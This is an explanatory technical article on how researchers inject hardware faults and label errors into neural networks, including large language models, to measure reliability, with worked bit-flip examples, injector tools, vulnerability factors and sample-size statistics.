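# Software fault injection and hardware testing for studying how machine learning systems withstand hardware faults

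## Hardware faults in neural networks and the ways to test for them

Neural networks run on physical chips, which sometimes store or compute a number wrongly. A neutron may flip a bit in memory, or a badly made multiplier may return the wrong product for certain inputs. Such faults can make even a well-trained model give a wrong answer on clean input. Robustness to hardware faults is the degree to which a machine learning system still behaves correctly when they occur. It differs from adversarial robustness, which concerns attackers who alter the input while the hardware works as designed.

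Researchers use several words for roughly the same property, the ability to withstand hardware faults. *Methods for Reliability Assessment and Enhancement of Deep Neural Networks Hardware Accelerators* (Taheri, 2025) reserves "reliability" for hardware that performs correctly in the presence of faults, "resilience" for a network whose accuracy survives them, and "robustness" for tolerance of noise or malicious changes in inputs and parameters. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) defines resilience as the capability to tolerate hardware faults. Because usage varies, it helps to check what a given study disturbed.

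Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately cause a fault in a running or simulated system and compare the result with a fault-free run, called the golden run. Every such experiment uses a fault model, an assumption about what a fault looks like. The usual model is a single flipped bit in a single number, though real faults are more varied.

### Where faults come from

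Particle strikes are the classic cause of transient faults, or soft errors, which disrupt a circuit without damaging it. Neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from the chip's packaging release electric charge as they pass through silicon. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes how this charge can build up at a transistor and flip the circuit's state. Small transistors and low operating voltages make these faults easier to trigger, and *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering language-model training after faults, lists both alongside radiation. *AFarePart* (2025), which deals with chips for small low-power devices, adds voltage noise and timing violations, where a signal arrives too late for the circuit that should read it.

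A transient fault in arithmetic logic lasts about one clock cycle, but in memory the wrong bit stays until a new value overwrites it. A flipped bit in a weight (one of the numbers a network learns in training) can therefore corrupt every prediction until the program reloads the model.

Permanent faults are lasting flaws in the chip. Some are manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, and a weak chip may pass every test and then begin to fail within weeks or months of installation. Vavelidou and colleagues report that operators of very large data centres find defects that silently corrupt results in roughly one device per thousand. Ageing also causes permanent faults, because transistors switch more slowly as they wear, until signals start to arrive too late. Design bugs are permanent faults too, and they affect most or all of the chips in a batch.

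The standard model of a permanent fault is a wire stuck at 0 or 1, but a permanent fault may cause errors only some of the time. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes circuit paths that have become slightly too slow and give wrong values only at particular voltages or clock frequencies. Vavelidou and colleagues showed that even a wire that is always stuck can produce irregular errors. In a simulation of CVA6, an open-source processor, they permanently forced to 1 the control signal that indicates that the next instruction's first operand is ready. Then they ran the same multiplication twice in a row. The first multiplication used zero as its first operand because the processor had not finished loading the correct value. The load had finished by the time the second one ran, so its product was correct.

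Ruospo and colleagues point out that the stuck-wire and flipped-bit models do not cover delays, broken lines, unwanted connections between wires or brief electrical pulses, all of which occur in modern chips. They still consider the two models good enough for useful studies of application-level fault tolerance, and nearly all the literature relies on them.

### One flipped bit in full

The damage from a flipped bit depends enormously on which bit it is. Neural networks commonly keep their numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. The 32-bit version has one sign bit (bit 31), eight exponent bits (30 to 23) and 23 mantissa bits (22 to 0). The sign makes the number positive or negative, the exponent sets its scale, and the mantissa holds its digits. For ordinary numbers the value is

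(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

Take 0.2, a plausible weight. It equals 1.6 × 2^−3, so the sign bit is 0 and the exponent field holds −3 + 127 = 124. The mantissa holds the 0.6 after the point. Since 0.6 has no finite binary expansion, the computer rounds it, and the stored number is really about 0.2000000030. In bits:

```
sign   exponent   mantissa
0      01111100   10011001100110011001101
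```

Now flip bit 30, the highest bit of the exponent. The field changes from 01111100 to 11111100, or from 124 to 252. The scale becomes 2^125 in place of 2^−3, and 1.6 × 2^125 is about 6.8 × 10^37. One bit has multiplied the weight by 2^128. Flipping bit 0, at the other end, turns the stored number into about 0.1999999881, a change of fifteen billionths. Other positions fall in between:

| Flipped bit | Part of the number | 0.2 becomes |
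|---|---|---|
| 31 | Sign | −0.2 |
| 30 | Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10^37 |
| 29 | Second-highest exponent bit | 1.1 × 10^−20 |
| 23 | Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| 22 | Highest mantissa bit | 0.1375 |
| 0 | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.1999999881 |

The number shrank almost to zero because bit 29 flipped from 1 to 0. Bit 30 is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most weights in a typical network, so flipping it nearly always makes the number enormous. If the original magnitude is between 1 and 2, the flip sets every exponent bit to 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and "not a number".

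Narrower number formats can limit the error a single bit flip causes. In the common 16-bit format with five exponent bits, the worst flip turns 0.2 into about 13,100. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a single flip changes it by at most 128 steps. An experiment's result therefore depends heavily on which bits it flips. *AFarePart*, for example, flips only the least significant bits of integer weights, on the grounds that such faults are especially common in low-power devices. That may suit voltage-related errors, but a particle strike can flip a high bit as easily as a low one.

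### From the circuit to the model's answer

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the physical event or flaw, an error is the wrong value it produces inside the system, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside. A fault may never produce an error, or the error may disappear before it causes a failure.

Suppose a particle flips bit 30 of the weight 0.2 in a chip's memory. If the program overwrites that location before reading it, the flip has no effect. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits, may also repair the flip. Otherwise the program reads 6.8 × 10^37 and uses it in a neuron. The neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. If the input for the corrupted weight is zero, the error doesn't change the sum, because zero times any finite number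 is zero. Zero inputs are common in networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with 0. If the input is 0.5, the product is 3.4 × 10^37, far larger than everything else in the sum. If the weight had been −0.2, the same flip would have made the sum hugely negative, ReLU would have turned it into 0, and the network would have lost only that neuron's contribution.

The wrong number then passes into the next layer, where many neurons may use it. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) traces an error through the successive layers of a language model until it changes a token, one of the word fragments that the model produces. The model then uses that token as input for the next one, so the text can drift away from the golden run long after the hardware has recovered. Errors can also persist during training. Tyagi and colleagues note that the computation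 uses a corrupted activation (a neuron's output) once and discards it, whereas a corrupted weight gradient, the number that tells the training program how to adjust a weight, goes into the model's parameters.

One physical fault may also corrupt many numbers, since a chip reuses the same few circuits for many neurons. When Tyagi and colleagues simulated stuck bits in parts of an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) used for AI training, a fault in a matrix-multiplication circuit corrupted 3 × 3 patches of the result, and a fault in a line of cache memory corrupted a whole row.

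Researchers classify faults by their outcome. A masked fault leaves the output unchanged. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result without any error signal. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) ends in a crash, a hang or an error report. DUEs are disruptive, but unlike SDCs, they are noticed. A mechanism that detects errors without correcting them turns some SDCs into DUEs.

For a neural network, SDC is a broad category because it includes changes in the seventh decimal place of the raw output that affect nobody. A critical SDC is one that changes the model's decision. *MCEL* (2026) defines this formally for classifiers. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and an error-induced misclassification occurs when the prediction with the error differs from the prediction without it. If a classifier scores a picture 7.1 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog", a fault that lowers the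 cat score to 6.4 causes an SDC, while one that lowers it to 2.9 causes a critical SDC. Because the prediction is compared with the golden run, not the true label, a fault that happens to correct a mistake also counts as critical.

These definitions vary between studies. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, count any changed token as an SDC, so a harmless synonym falls in the same class as a wrong diagnosis. Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, put programs that run past a time limit in a separate class, where others would record a DUE. Some studies report lost accuracy instead of these classes, and Ruospo and colleagues ask whether a fall from 90% to 88% should count as a failure. SDC rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies define an SDC the same way.

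### Where researchers introduce the fault

Researchers can introduce faults at any level between the physical circuit and the finished model. The levels differ in what researchers can disturb and how much of the effect they can observe.

| Level | What the researcher corrupts | Equipment needed | What the researcher can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Weights, activations, gradients or input data inside software such as PyTorch | The model, its code and a computer able to run it | Every intermediate array of numbers and the final output, but none of the chip's internal control |
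| Instruction | Registers (small, fast stores) that machine instructions read or write while a program runs on a real processor | A processor of the relevant kind and a tool that adds code to the running program | The affected instruction and register, the program's output, crashes and hangs |
| Register-transfer level (RTL) | Registers and signals in a simulated description of the chip | The chip's design files and a simulator | In principle, every register and signal in each clock cycle |
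| Gate | Single logic gates, or the wires between them, in a more detailed simulation | A gate-by-gate version of the design and a simulator | In principle, the output of every gate, and late signals if the simulation includes timing |
| Physical chip | Whatever a particle beam or an existing defect disturbs | The chip, a computer to monitor it and, for a beam test, access to a radiation facility | Outputs, crashes and error logs, usually without the exact origin of the fault |

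Framework-level injection is also called application-level or algorithm-level injection. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues point out in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* that it can alter only the network's own numbers and the logic of the high-level program. It has no direct equivalent for a fault in the circuit that decides which instruction runs next. A beam test, which exposes a real, working chip to particles, includes such faults along with the others, but the experimenter does not control where or when they strike.

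Some methods fall between the categories in the table. Microarchitecture-level simulators model a processor's caches, register files and other storage cycle by cycle without describing every circuit. Researchers can also load a chip design into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with rewirable circuits, and flip bits in the memory that holds the FPGA's configuration.

### Vulnerability factors and what they assume

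Researchers summarize the results of many fault injections as a probability so that they can compare hardware structures or programs. The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is the probability that a fault in a given hardware structure, such as a register file, changes the program's outcome. It depends on both the chip and the program. A branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next so that the processor can start early, has an AVF of zero because the processor discards wrong guesses, so a fault there slows the program without changing its outcome.

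The program vulnerability factor (PVF) assumes that a fault has already reached a register or memory location visible to software, and measures how often the program's outcome then changes. Sridharan and Kaeli introduced it in 2009. Their abstract, reproduced in UNIST ICCL's *Short Review*, presents PVF as a way to assess software's contribution to vulnerability independently of hardware. PVF can change when the program is recompiled or given a new input, but it should not change with a new chip design.

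Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021), in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, use the term software vulnerability factor (SVF) for experiments that corrupt a single instruction as it executes. The fault lasts for only that instruction, whereas the wrong value in a PVF experiment stays in its register, affecting every instruction that reads it, until the program overwrites it. SVF measurements also exclude the operating system's own instructions.

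In the language of probability, the factors condition on different events:

- AVF = P(outcome changes | a bit in the hardware structure flips)
- PVF = P(outcome changes | a value in software-visible storage is already wrong)
- SVF = P(outcome changes | an executing instruction has a wrong value)

The AVF can be much lower than the probability that a fault changes the program's outcome once it has reached the software. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 bit flips hit a register file. Of these, 950 land in registers whose contents the program will never use again, and 50 reach the software, where 30 change the outcome. The AVF is 30 in 1,000, or 3%, but the probability for faults that reach the software is 30 in 50, or 60%.

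Multiplying SVF by the share of hardware faults that reach software, here 5%, gives AVF only if the faults injected in the software experiment resemble the 50 that got through the hardware, and usually they do not. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos list several ways a hardware fault can surface: as wrong data, a wrong operand, a different instruction, or damage to finished output still waiting in a hardware structure. SVF studies generally inject only wrong data. On GPUs, Yang and colleagues measure SVF by flipping bits in the register that an instruction has just written, while their AVF covers every bit of a structure, including idle ones. They therefore compare how the two measures rank programs, not the absolute values.

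*PVF* (2024) uses the same initials for a *parameter* vulnerability factor, the probability that corrupting a particular model parameter, one of the model's learned numbers, leads to an incorrect output, such as a wrong image classification. None of the software-side factors yields a failure rate alone, because each assumes the corruption has occurred and leaves out how often the hardware produces it. AVF is defined for hardware bits, so engineers can combine it with measured fault rates to estimate failures in time (FIT), the number of failures expected in one billion hours of operation.

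## Corrupting values inside the ML framework: how it works and why it is fast

Most neural networks run inside a framework, a software library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow that supplies the layers and the code to execute them. The framework keeps weights and activations in tensors, arrays of numbers that an ordinary program can read and overwrite. Framework-level injection uses a few lines of Python to change one of these numbers. The rest of the computation then continues with the wrong value, much as it would if a real fault had changed that number. The researcher can do this without physical access to the chip and without knowing which chip it is.

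### One trial from start to finish

A trial on an image classifier goes like this:

1. The researcher runs the unmodified network on a fixed set of images and saves the outputs as the golden run.
2. A random number generator picks a site, meaning a layer, a position in that layer's tensor and a bit.
3. The program attaches a hook to the layer. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever the layer runs, and it can change what goes into the layer or what comes out.
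4. The same images make another forward pass, the trip from the first layer to the last. When the chosen layer finishes, the hook flips the bit and hands the altered tensor to the next layer.
5. The program compares the new outputs with the golden run, records the outcome, removes the hook and returns to step 2.

*Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) gives the same loop in seven lines of pseudocode for stuck bits in weights. A fault is classed as "safe" if the network's top answer stays the same and its confidence in that answer changes by less than 5%, and "unsafe" otherwise. The loop has to undo each fault before injecting the next, because a leftover fault would contaminate every later trial.

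The flip itself takes a small trick, since frameworks treat a weight as a number and not as a row of bits. Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026), in *SENTRY*, a study of transformers that classify images, write it as

w* = unpack(pack(w) ⊕ 2^b)

Here "pack" reads the 32 bits of the weight w as an integer, ⊕ (exclusive or) flips only bit b, and "unpack" reads the result as a floating-point number again. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) extends this to many flips at once. For each array of weights or activations, its tool, LLMEI, builds an "error map", a tensor that marks the bits to flip, and applies the whole map in one operation. The user sets either a flip rate or a fixed number of flips.

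Weights exist before the network runs, so the program can corrupt them in advance and then run the network at full speed. Activations are computed from the input during the forward pass, so the program has to corrupt them while the network is running.

### Where the method came from, and where the speed comes from

*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) was one of three tools that established the approach. It works with the Keras framework and expresses faults as tensor operations, which a GPU can execute along with the network's own arithmetic. Even with faults in activations, the slowdown stayed below 3.5 times. Reagen and colleagues contrast this with general-purpose injectors that add code to a running program and can slow it down by up to 488 times.

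*TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) copies a TensorFlow network's whole graph of operations and replaces each operation with a Python version that can inject a fault. It works on a copy because TensorFlow at the time did not let a program alter a graph after construction. The copy does not use TensorFlow's optimized low-level code, and injection made the test programs 21 to 131 times slower. For one image classifier, the time for 50 predictions rose from under 4 seconds to 300. Most experiments still took only three or four hours to inject 10,000 faults.

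Hooks removed most of that overhead. Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *PyTorchFI*, chose them over two other designs. Adding a fault-injecting layer after every convolution would have forced users to rebuild their models, and editing PyTorch's source code would have meant keeping separate versions for each kind of processor and repairing them after every release. In their measurements on 19 networks, injection changed the running time by less than 10 milliseconds on both CPUs and GPUs. PyTorchFI can also give each image in a batch its own activation fault, so a single forward pass can run many trials. This doesn't work for weights, because all the images in a batch share them.

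This method is fast because the network runs on a real processor with its normal optimized code, and the only extra work is a short function at one layer. A chip simulator must compute the circuit's state at every cycle. In their comparison of injection approaches, Ruospo and colleagues cite a seven-layer network that took about 25 minutes to classify one input in a hardware simulation. Mahmoud and colleagues put the speed advantage of high-level models at four to six orders of magnitude.

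### LLMFI, an injector for language models

A language model complicates the loop because one answer takes many forward passes. The model first reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and stores intermediate results for each prompt token in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid computing them again. It then produces one token per pass, reading the cache and adding to it each time. A fault can occur in any of these passes, so Huang and colleagues built LLMFI, which works with PyTorch and the Hugging Face model library, to control which pass receives the fault.

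The user describes the experiment in a configuration file, and three components carry it out. One of them, the injector, sets the type of fault. To imitate a fault in an arithmetic circuit, it uses a hook that runs after a layer and flips a bit in one of the layer's output activations. To imitate a memory fault, it uses a hook that runs before the layer and flips a bit in one of the layer's weights. The wrong activation directly affects only one forward pass, while the wrong weight stays in place for the rest of the answer.

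The inspector finds the location by reading the structure of the chosen model and matching the names of its parts against a pattern from the user. It works this way because companies name and divide the parts of their models differently. The target can be a whole transformer block, a layer inside the block (such as self-attention), or a single submodule of that layer. The main models in the study have 28 to 32 transformer blocks.

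The scheduler determines whether a fault is injected during prefill, at the first output token, or at any later step of the decode loop, which generates the rest of the answer. Prefill normally produces the first output token, but LLMFI runs an extra pass to separate the two so that researchers can corrupt the stored context and the first token independently.

Chatbots usually choose each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, so two fault-free runs can give different answers, and a mismatch with the golden run would not show that a fault caused it. LLMFI therefore forces greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the highest-scoring token. The golden run then repeats exactly, so any difference comes from the fault. However, the results apply only to greedy decoding. Under random choice, a fault that shifts the scores without changing which token scores highest could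 still change the text.

Injecting faults this way adds little time. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a multiple-choice science question from the ARC test took 780 to 840 milliseconds without injection and 870 to 920 with it. Injection added about 10% to the running time for short answers and 10 to 15% for long ones.

### What LLMFI found

Huang and colleagues tested three main models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters: Phi, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. They ran nine multiple-choice tasks and four generative ones (two in mathematics, two in programming). Each trial flipped one bit at a random place in a random transformer block, and they repeated every setting ten times per question. The study used about 3,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPUs.

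They report accuracy losses of up to 4.25% on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01% on generative ones. Their results show that these are percentage points, averaged over the three models. The first comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the second from HumanEval, in which the model writes short programs and the computer tests them. The points lost on those two tasks were:

| Task and fault-free accuracy | Fault | Prefill | First token | Later step |
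|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, 83.71% | Activation | 0.90 | 4.25 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, 83.71% | Weight | 1.67 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| HumanEval, 42.43% | Activation | 2.26 | 3.95 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval, 42.43% | Weight | 4.21 | 5.01 | 0.58 |

Some losses were larger than the average. With weight faults at the first token, Gemma's HumanEval score fell by about a sixth, from 32.22% to 26.91%. The drop in accuracy also understates how many answers changed, because a fault that corrects a mistake cancels out one that causes a mistake.

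The zeros for BoolQ occur because the first token is the answer in a multiple-choice task, so later faults cannot change it. An activation fault at the first token disturbs the computation that picks the answer. A weight fault at that moment has less opportunity to do harm because the model is processing only one token. Weight faults did more damage than activation faults during prefill, when a faulty weight is applied to every token of the prompt and corrupts the stored context.

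On long answers, weight faults did more harm than activation faults at every stage, though sometimes only slightly more. A corrupted weight disturbs every later pass too, whereas generation mostly continues normally after an activation fault that doesn't change the current token. The timing of a fault within an answer also mattered. For one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but dropped by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect that those steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in a calculation.

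One bit position causes most of the harm. LLMFI's main experiments use a 16-bit format in which bit 14 is the highest exponent bit. When activation faults during prefill always hit bit 14, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ dropped from 84.00% to 62.79%; no other position took it below 80%. A random flip hits bit 14 one time in sixteen, and a sixteenth of that 21-point drop is 1.3 points, almost exactly what Phi lost to random flips at the same stage. Bhaduri and colleagues found the same concentration in their smaller image classifier. Flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit weight made it fail 87% of the time, and that position accounted for roughly 95% of all failures.

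The fault's location within the model mattered less. Phi's accuracy on ARC stayed between 81.3% and 82.2% when activation faults struck any of its first 29 blocks, and fell to just over 80% when they struck the last three, after which little computation remains to dilute an error. Within the last block, the most fragile part was the matrix that compresses a wide layer back to the model's normal width. Huang and colleagues argue that compression concentrates an error and expansion spreads it out. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of a few submodules that also differ in other ways.

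A larger version of Phi, with 41.9 billion parameters, is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks. It withstood weight faults better than the small model, losing 0.7 points on ARC rather than 1.4. Only 20 to 30% of the experts were active, so many flips hit weights the model didn't use to produce its answer.

A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading, because a model that is close to guessing has few correct answers to lose. On MMMLU, a multilingual test, the three models averaged only 43.6% without faults, and activation faults at the first token lowered that average by just half a point. Huang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the poor starting accuracy and warn against reading it as resilience.

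Fast trials also make it practical to test protections. One protection tested with LLMFI generates the first token twice and starts again if the two copies disagree. It caught 82% of the harmful faults in prefill and first-token trials and delayed the first token by 3.4%. Another adds arithmetic checks to about 31% of the matrix-multiplication work and recovered 80 to 90% of the lost accuracy. These percentages are for the single bit flips that LLMFI injected, and could be quite different for a chip that produces other kinds of error.

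### Why thousands of trials are necessary

Phi has 3.8 billion weights of 16 bits each, so a single bit flip could occur in about 61 billion places. At 0.9 seconds per trial, testing all of them on one prompt would take around 1,700 years. Bhaduri and colleagues estimate that exhaustive testing would take 56 years for an image classifier with 5.5 million parameters. Researchers therefore test a random sample and must decide how large to make it.

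Suppose a fraction p of all possible flips would make the network fail. Each random trial then fails with probability p. After n independent trials the estimate of p is the number of failures divided by n, and its standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For large n the estimate follows the bell-shaped normal distribution closely, so 95% of the time it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. Write t for this multiplier (2.576 for 99% confidence) and e for the margin of error the researcher will accept. Setting e = t√(p(1 − p) / n) and solving for n gives

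n = t² p(1 − p) / e²

The researcher does not know p in advance, because p is what the experiment is meant to estimate. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so assuming that value is the cautious choice. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604. At 0.9 seconds each, these runs take 2.4 hours.

When the number of possible faults N is small, sampling without repetition saves a few trials, and the formula becomes

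n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues applied this calculation to fault injection in *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009), after noticing that published experiments used random samples without quantifying the confidence in their results. The number of trials needed hardly depends on the size of the network. In a small digit classifier, Ruospo and colleagues needed 9,039 trials for a layer with 153,600 possible faults and 9,604 for one with 205 million.

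The margin and the failure rate matter far more:

| Margin at 95% confidence | Assumed failure rate | Trials | Time at 0.9 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 50% (worst case) | 9,604 | 2.4 hours |
| ±1 point | 3% | about 1,120 | 17 minutes |
| ±0.1 point | 50% (worst case) | 960,400 | 10 days |
| ±0.034 point | 0.34% | about 113,000 | 28 hours |

The last row shows why rare failures require more trials. A margin of error of one percentage point is useless when only 0.34% of flips cause a failure. The standard 9,604 trials would produce about 33 failures, leaving the estimate uncertain by about a third of its value. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 113,000 trials, and halving the failure rate would roughly double that number.

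Huang and colleagues tabulate LLMFI's results without confidence intervals, so these margins help in reading them. HumanEval has 164 problems, so ten trials per problem make 1,640 for each model and setting. If faults turn a right answer into a wrong one in 5% of those trials, the margin is about one percentage point either way, and probably more, because trials on the same problem are not fully independent. The gap between weight and activation faults during prefill, nearly two points when averaged over three models, looks reliable, but the gap of about one point at the first token is less certain.

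A sample large enough for the whole network may be far too small for individual layers. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) checks this against results from injecting every possible stuck bit into the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The formula gave a sample of 16,625 trials for the whole network, but only 27 of them fell in the first layer. Per-layer estimates from this sample missed the one-point target, with an average margin of 1.57 points. Sampling each layer separately met the target but took 307,650 trials. Lowering p for bits that barely change a weight cut the total to 207,837, and the average margin was still only 0.08 points.

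*TreeFI* (2026) refines the sampling for activations. Flipping the same bit does more damage to some numbers than to others, so TreeFI divides activations into intervals by value, measures a failure rate in each, and weights each rate by how often the fault-free network produces values in that interval.

The rule for choosing sites also matters. Bhaduri and colleagues describe picking a tensor at random and then a number inside it. This makes a parameter in a tiny tensor much more likely to be hit than one in a huge tensor, whereas particles strike memory in proportion to its area. The formula also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of inputs, so Ruospo and colleagues' one-point margin covers only the choice of faults. They used 37 images for the digit classifier and seven for an object detector, and one crowded picture of horses raised the detector's rate of unsafe faults by 10%.

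### Who can run these experiments

Anyone with a model's weights and a reasonably modern computer can inject faults this way. The code of LLMFI, TensorFI and PyTorchFI is public. PyTorchFI installs with a single command and needs as few as three lines of code, and Chen and colleagues designed TensorFI so that the user changes only one line of an existing program. Ruospo and colleagues tested ResNet-20 exhaustively on one consumer graphics card in 37 days, running 10,000 images for each of 17 million faults, a rate of more than five faults per second. Bhaduri and colleagues ran about 51,000 injections on a desktop processor in roughly 80 hours.

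Faults injected in software can also be repeated exactly. TensorFI's configuration file accepts a random seed, the starting value that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence again. With the same seed, model and inputs, another group can flip the same bit at the same moment and get the same wrong answer. They can also stop at every layer to see how the error spread, which is impossible for a past particle strike on a real chip.

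Large campaigns still take a lot of computing time. LLMFI's 3,000 GPU-hours would keep a single A100 busy for four months, and the mixture-of-experts model needed four A100s at once. The campaign covered only a few models, all small by current standards. Mahmoud and colleagues ran more than 107 million injections on six image classifiers, which is feasible when an inference takes a fraction of a second but not when each trial requires a long answer from a large language model. Outsiders cannot run such tests on commercial models whose weights are secret.

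### What the speed costs

The method is fast because it leaves out the chip, and three things go missing with it.

Injecting faults in the framework doesn't show how often they happen. Like the software-side vulnerability factors, the result assumes that a number is already wrong, so converting it to failures per hour requires a separate fault rate. Ares, the tool by Reagen and colleagues, requires the user to supply that rate. When they compared Ares with a real accelerator whose memory made errors at low voltage, they took the error rate at each voltage from counters on the chip. The predicted classification error was within 12% of the measured one on average. This was a favourable test because the real faults were flipped bits in stored weights, the same kind of fault that Ares injects.

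The second is which faults the hardware stops before they reach the software. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that error-correcting memory may repair single flips. They study single flips anyway, arguing that not every GPU or on-chip memory has full protection and that one flip is the smallest disturbance worth studying. They also tried two flips in the same weight, which simple error correction may not repair. Phi's average over the 13 tasks fell from 65.5% without faults to 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two, so the second flip more than doubled the drop.

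The third is the pattern of errors. A hook could write the 3 × 3 patches of errors from Tyagi and colleagues' simulations into a tensor as easily as a single bit flip, but the researcher has to know the pattern first. Ruospo and colleagues point out that the possible patterns of multiple faults are practically infinite and that no statistical rule exists for choosing among them, so the results can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The choice can greatly affect the measured error rate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a recurrent network, a type that processes its input in sequence, gave a wrong answer less than 1% of the time with one flip per run and about 38% of the time with a flip in every type of operation.

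A confidence interval covers none of this. The distance between a software estimate and the truth about a chip has two parts:

estimate − true rate = (estimate − rate under the fault model) + (rate under the fault model − true rate)

Running more trials reduces sampling error but not the error that comes from the fault model. Bhaduri and colleagues estimate that 2.93% of single bit flips make their smaller classifier fail, give or take 0.34 percentage points at 99% confidence, and describe their framework as providing "formal reliability guarantees". The guarantee applies to random single flips in 32-bit weights. With a million trials, the margin would narrow to about 0.04 points, but researchers still wouldn't know whether a given chip produces such flips.

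Fault-model error does the most harm when estimating a product's failure rate and the least when studying the network itself. For example, the arithmetic gives an independent reason to expect that the highest exponent bit is more dangerous than the others. Ruospo and colleagues grade the precision of software-level injection as low to medium and that of radiation tests as very high. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) rejects software-level injection because "such faults do not propagate realistically through the computation". It also rules out chip simulation as too slow for training a language model, and instead corrupts the GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions.

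## Which faults software can represent, from training data to model output

That objection applies to some software faults much more than others. A wrong label that a researcher writes into a training set is identical to an annotator's mistake, because the training program reads the same wrong number in both cases. The experiment can be unrealistic only in how many labels it changes and which ones. A flipped bit in an activation, however, stands in for an event in a circuit, and that event may do something other than flip a single bit. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) put Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks, in particle beams and found that faults corrupted rectangular regions of a layer's output. An activation study can therefore misrepresent what a fault looks like as well as how often it happens.

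Researchers inject wrong labels and programming bugs in much the same way as hardware faults. These make a useful test case because the injected fault has exactly the same form as a real one.

### Wrong, missing and repeated training data

In *The Fault in Our Data Stars*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2022) used an injector called TF-DM to change labels, delete examples and repeat examples in three image collections. One held chest X-rays of children, with every label checked by two physicians. An image classifier trained on the original X-rays was right 90% of the time. When the same network was trained with 10% of the images randomly mislabelled, it was right 55% of the time, barely better than random guessing between "normal" and "pneumonia". Estimates of the share of wrong labels in public medical image collections run from 7.4% to 20%, so 10% is a reasonable figure to test.

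The full study tested seven networks, altering 10, 30 or 50% of the training data and running each configuration 20 times. It measured the share of test images that the golden model classified correctly and the faulty model did not. Deleting examples did less harm than mislabelling them, even when half the images in a traffic-sign dataset were deleted. Repeating examples had a similar effect to deleting them. Combining mislabelling with deletion or repetition did about as much damage as mislabelling alone.

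Those wrong labels fell on images at random, and people's mistakes do not. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured how much this matters. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with three workers per image. From the answers they calculated a transition matrix:

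T(i, j) = P(given label is j | true class is i)

Then they generated artificial labels with the same matrix. Trucks were mislabelled as cars equally often in both versions, but the artificial errors were equally likely to affect any truck, while people mostly mislabelled the ambiguous ones.

Standard training reached 92.9% accuracy on the clean labels. With 9% of labels wrong, accuracy fell to 87.8% when the errors were human and 92.1% when they were artificial. With 40% wrong, it fell to 77.7% and 86.7%, respectively. Wei and colleagues found that the network memorized human errors more easily, which they attribute to the misleading pictures that led workers to make them. The 40% set of human errors is partly artificial, because the researchers used a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one.

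The results also show that the label error rate alone is a poor predictor of the drop in performance. Artificially mislabeling about one in ten training images lowered performance by 35 points on the X-rays and by less than one point on CIFAR-10. The X-ray collection has about a tenth as many training images as CIFAR-10, and the networks and training procedures also differed.

No single correction factor can make results from artificial label errors match those from real ones, because even the direction of the difference varies. In *NoisywikiHow* (2023), a text classification benchmark, models coped much better with real label errors than with artificial ones at the same rate. Errors can also be correlated, which independent injection misses. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found duplicates in the training data for 36.1% of correctly labelled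 test pages but only 28.1% of those with a wrong or doubtful label. An injector that picks which labels to corrupt and which pages to duplicate separately would make the two shares equal.

Researchers must also decide whether to corrupt the data they use to check the model. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of labels wrong when the validation data contained the same systematic errors. Chan and colleagues could see the damage because they kept their test data clean, but a company that labels all its data with the same careless process might miss it.

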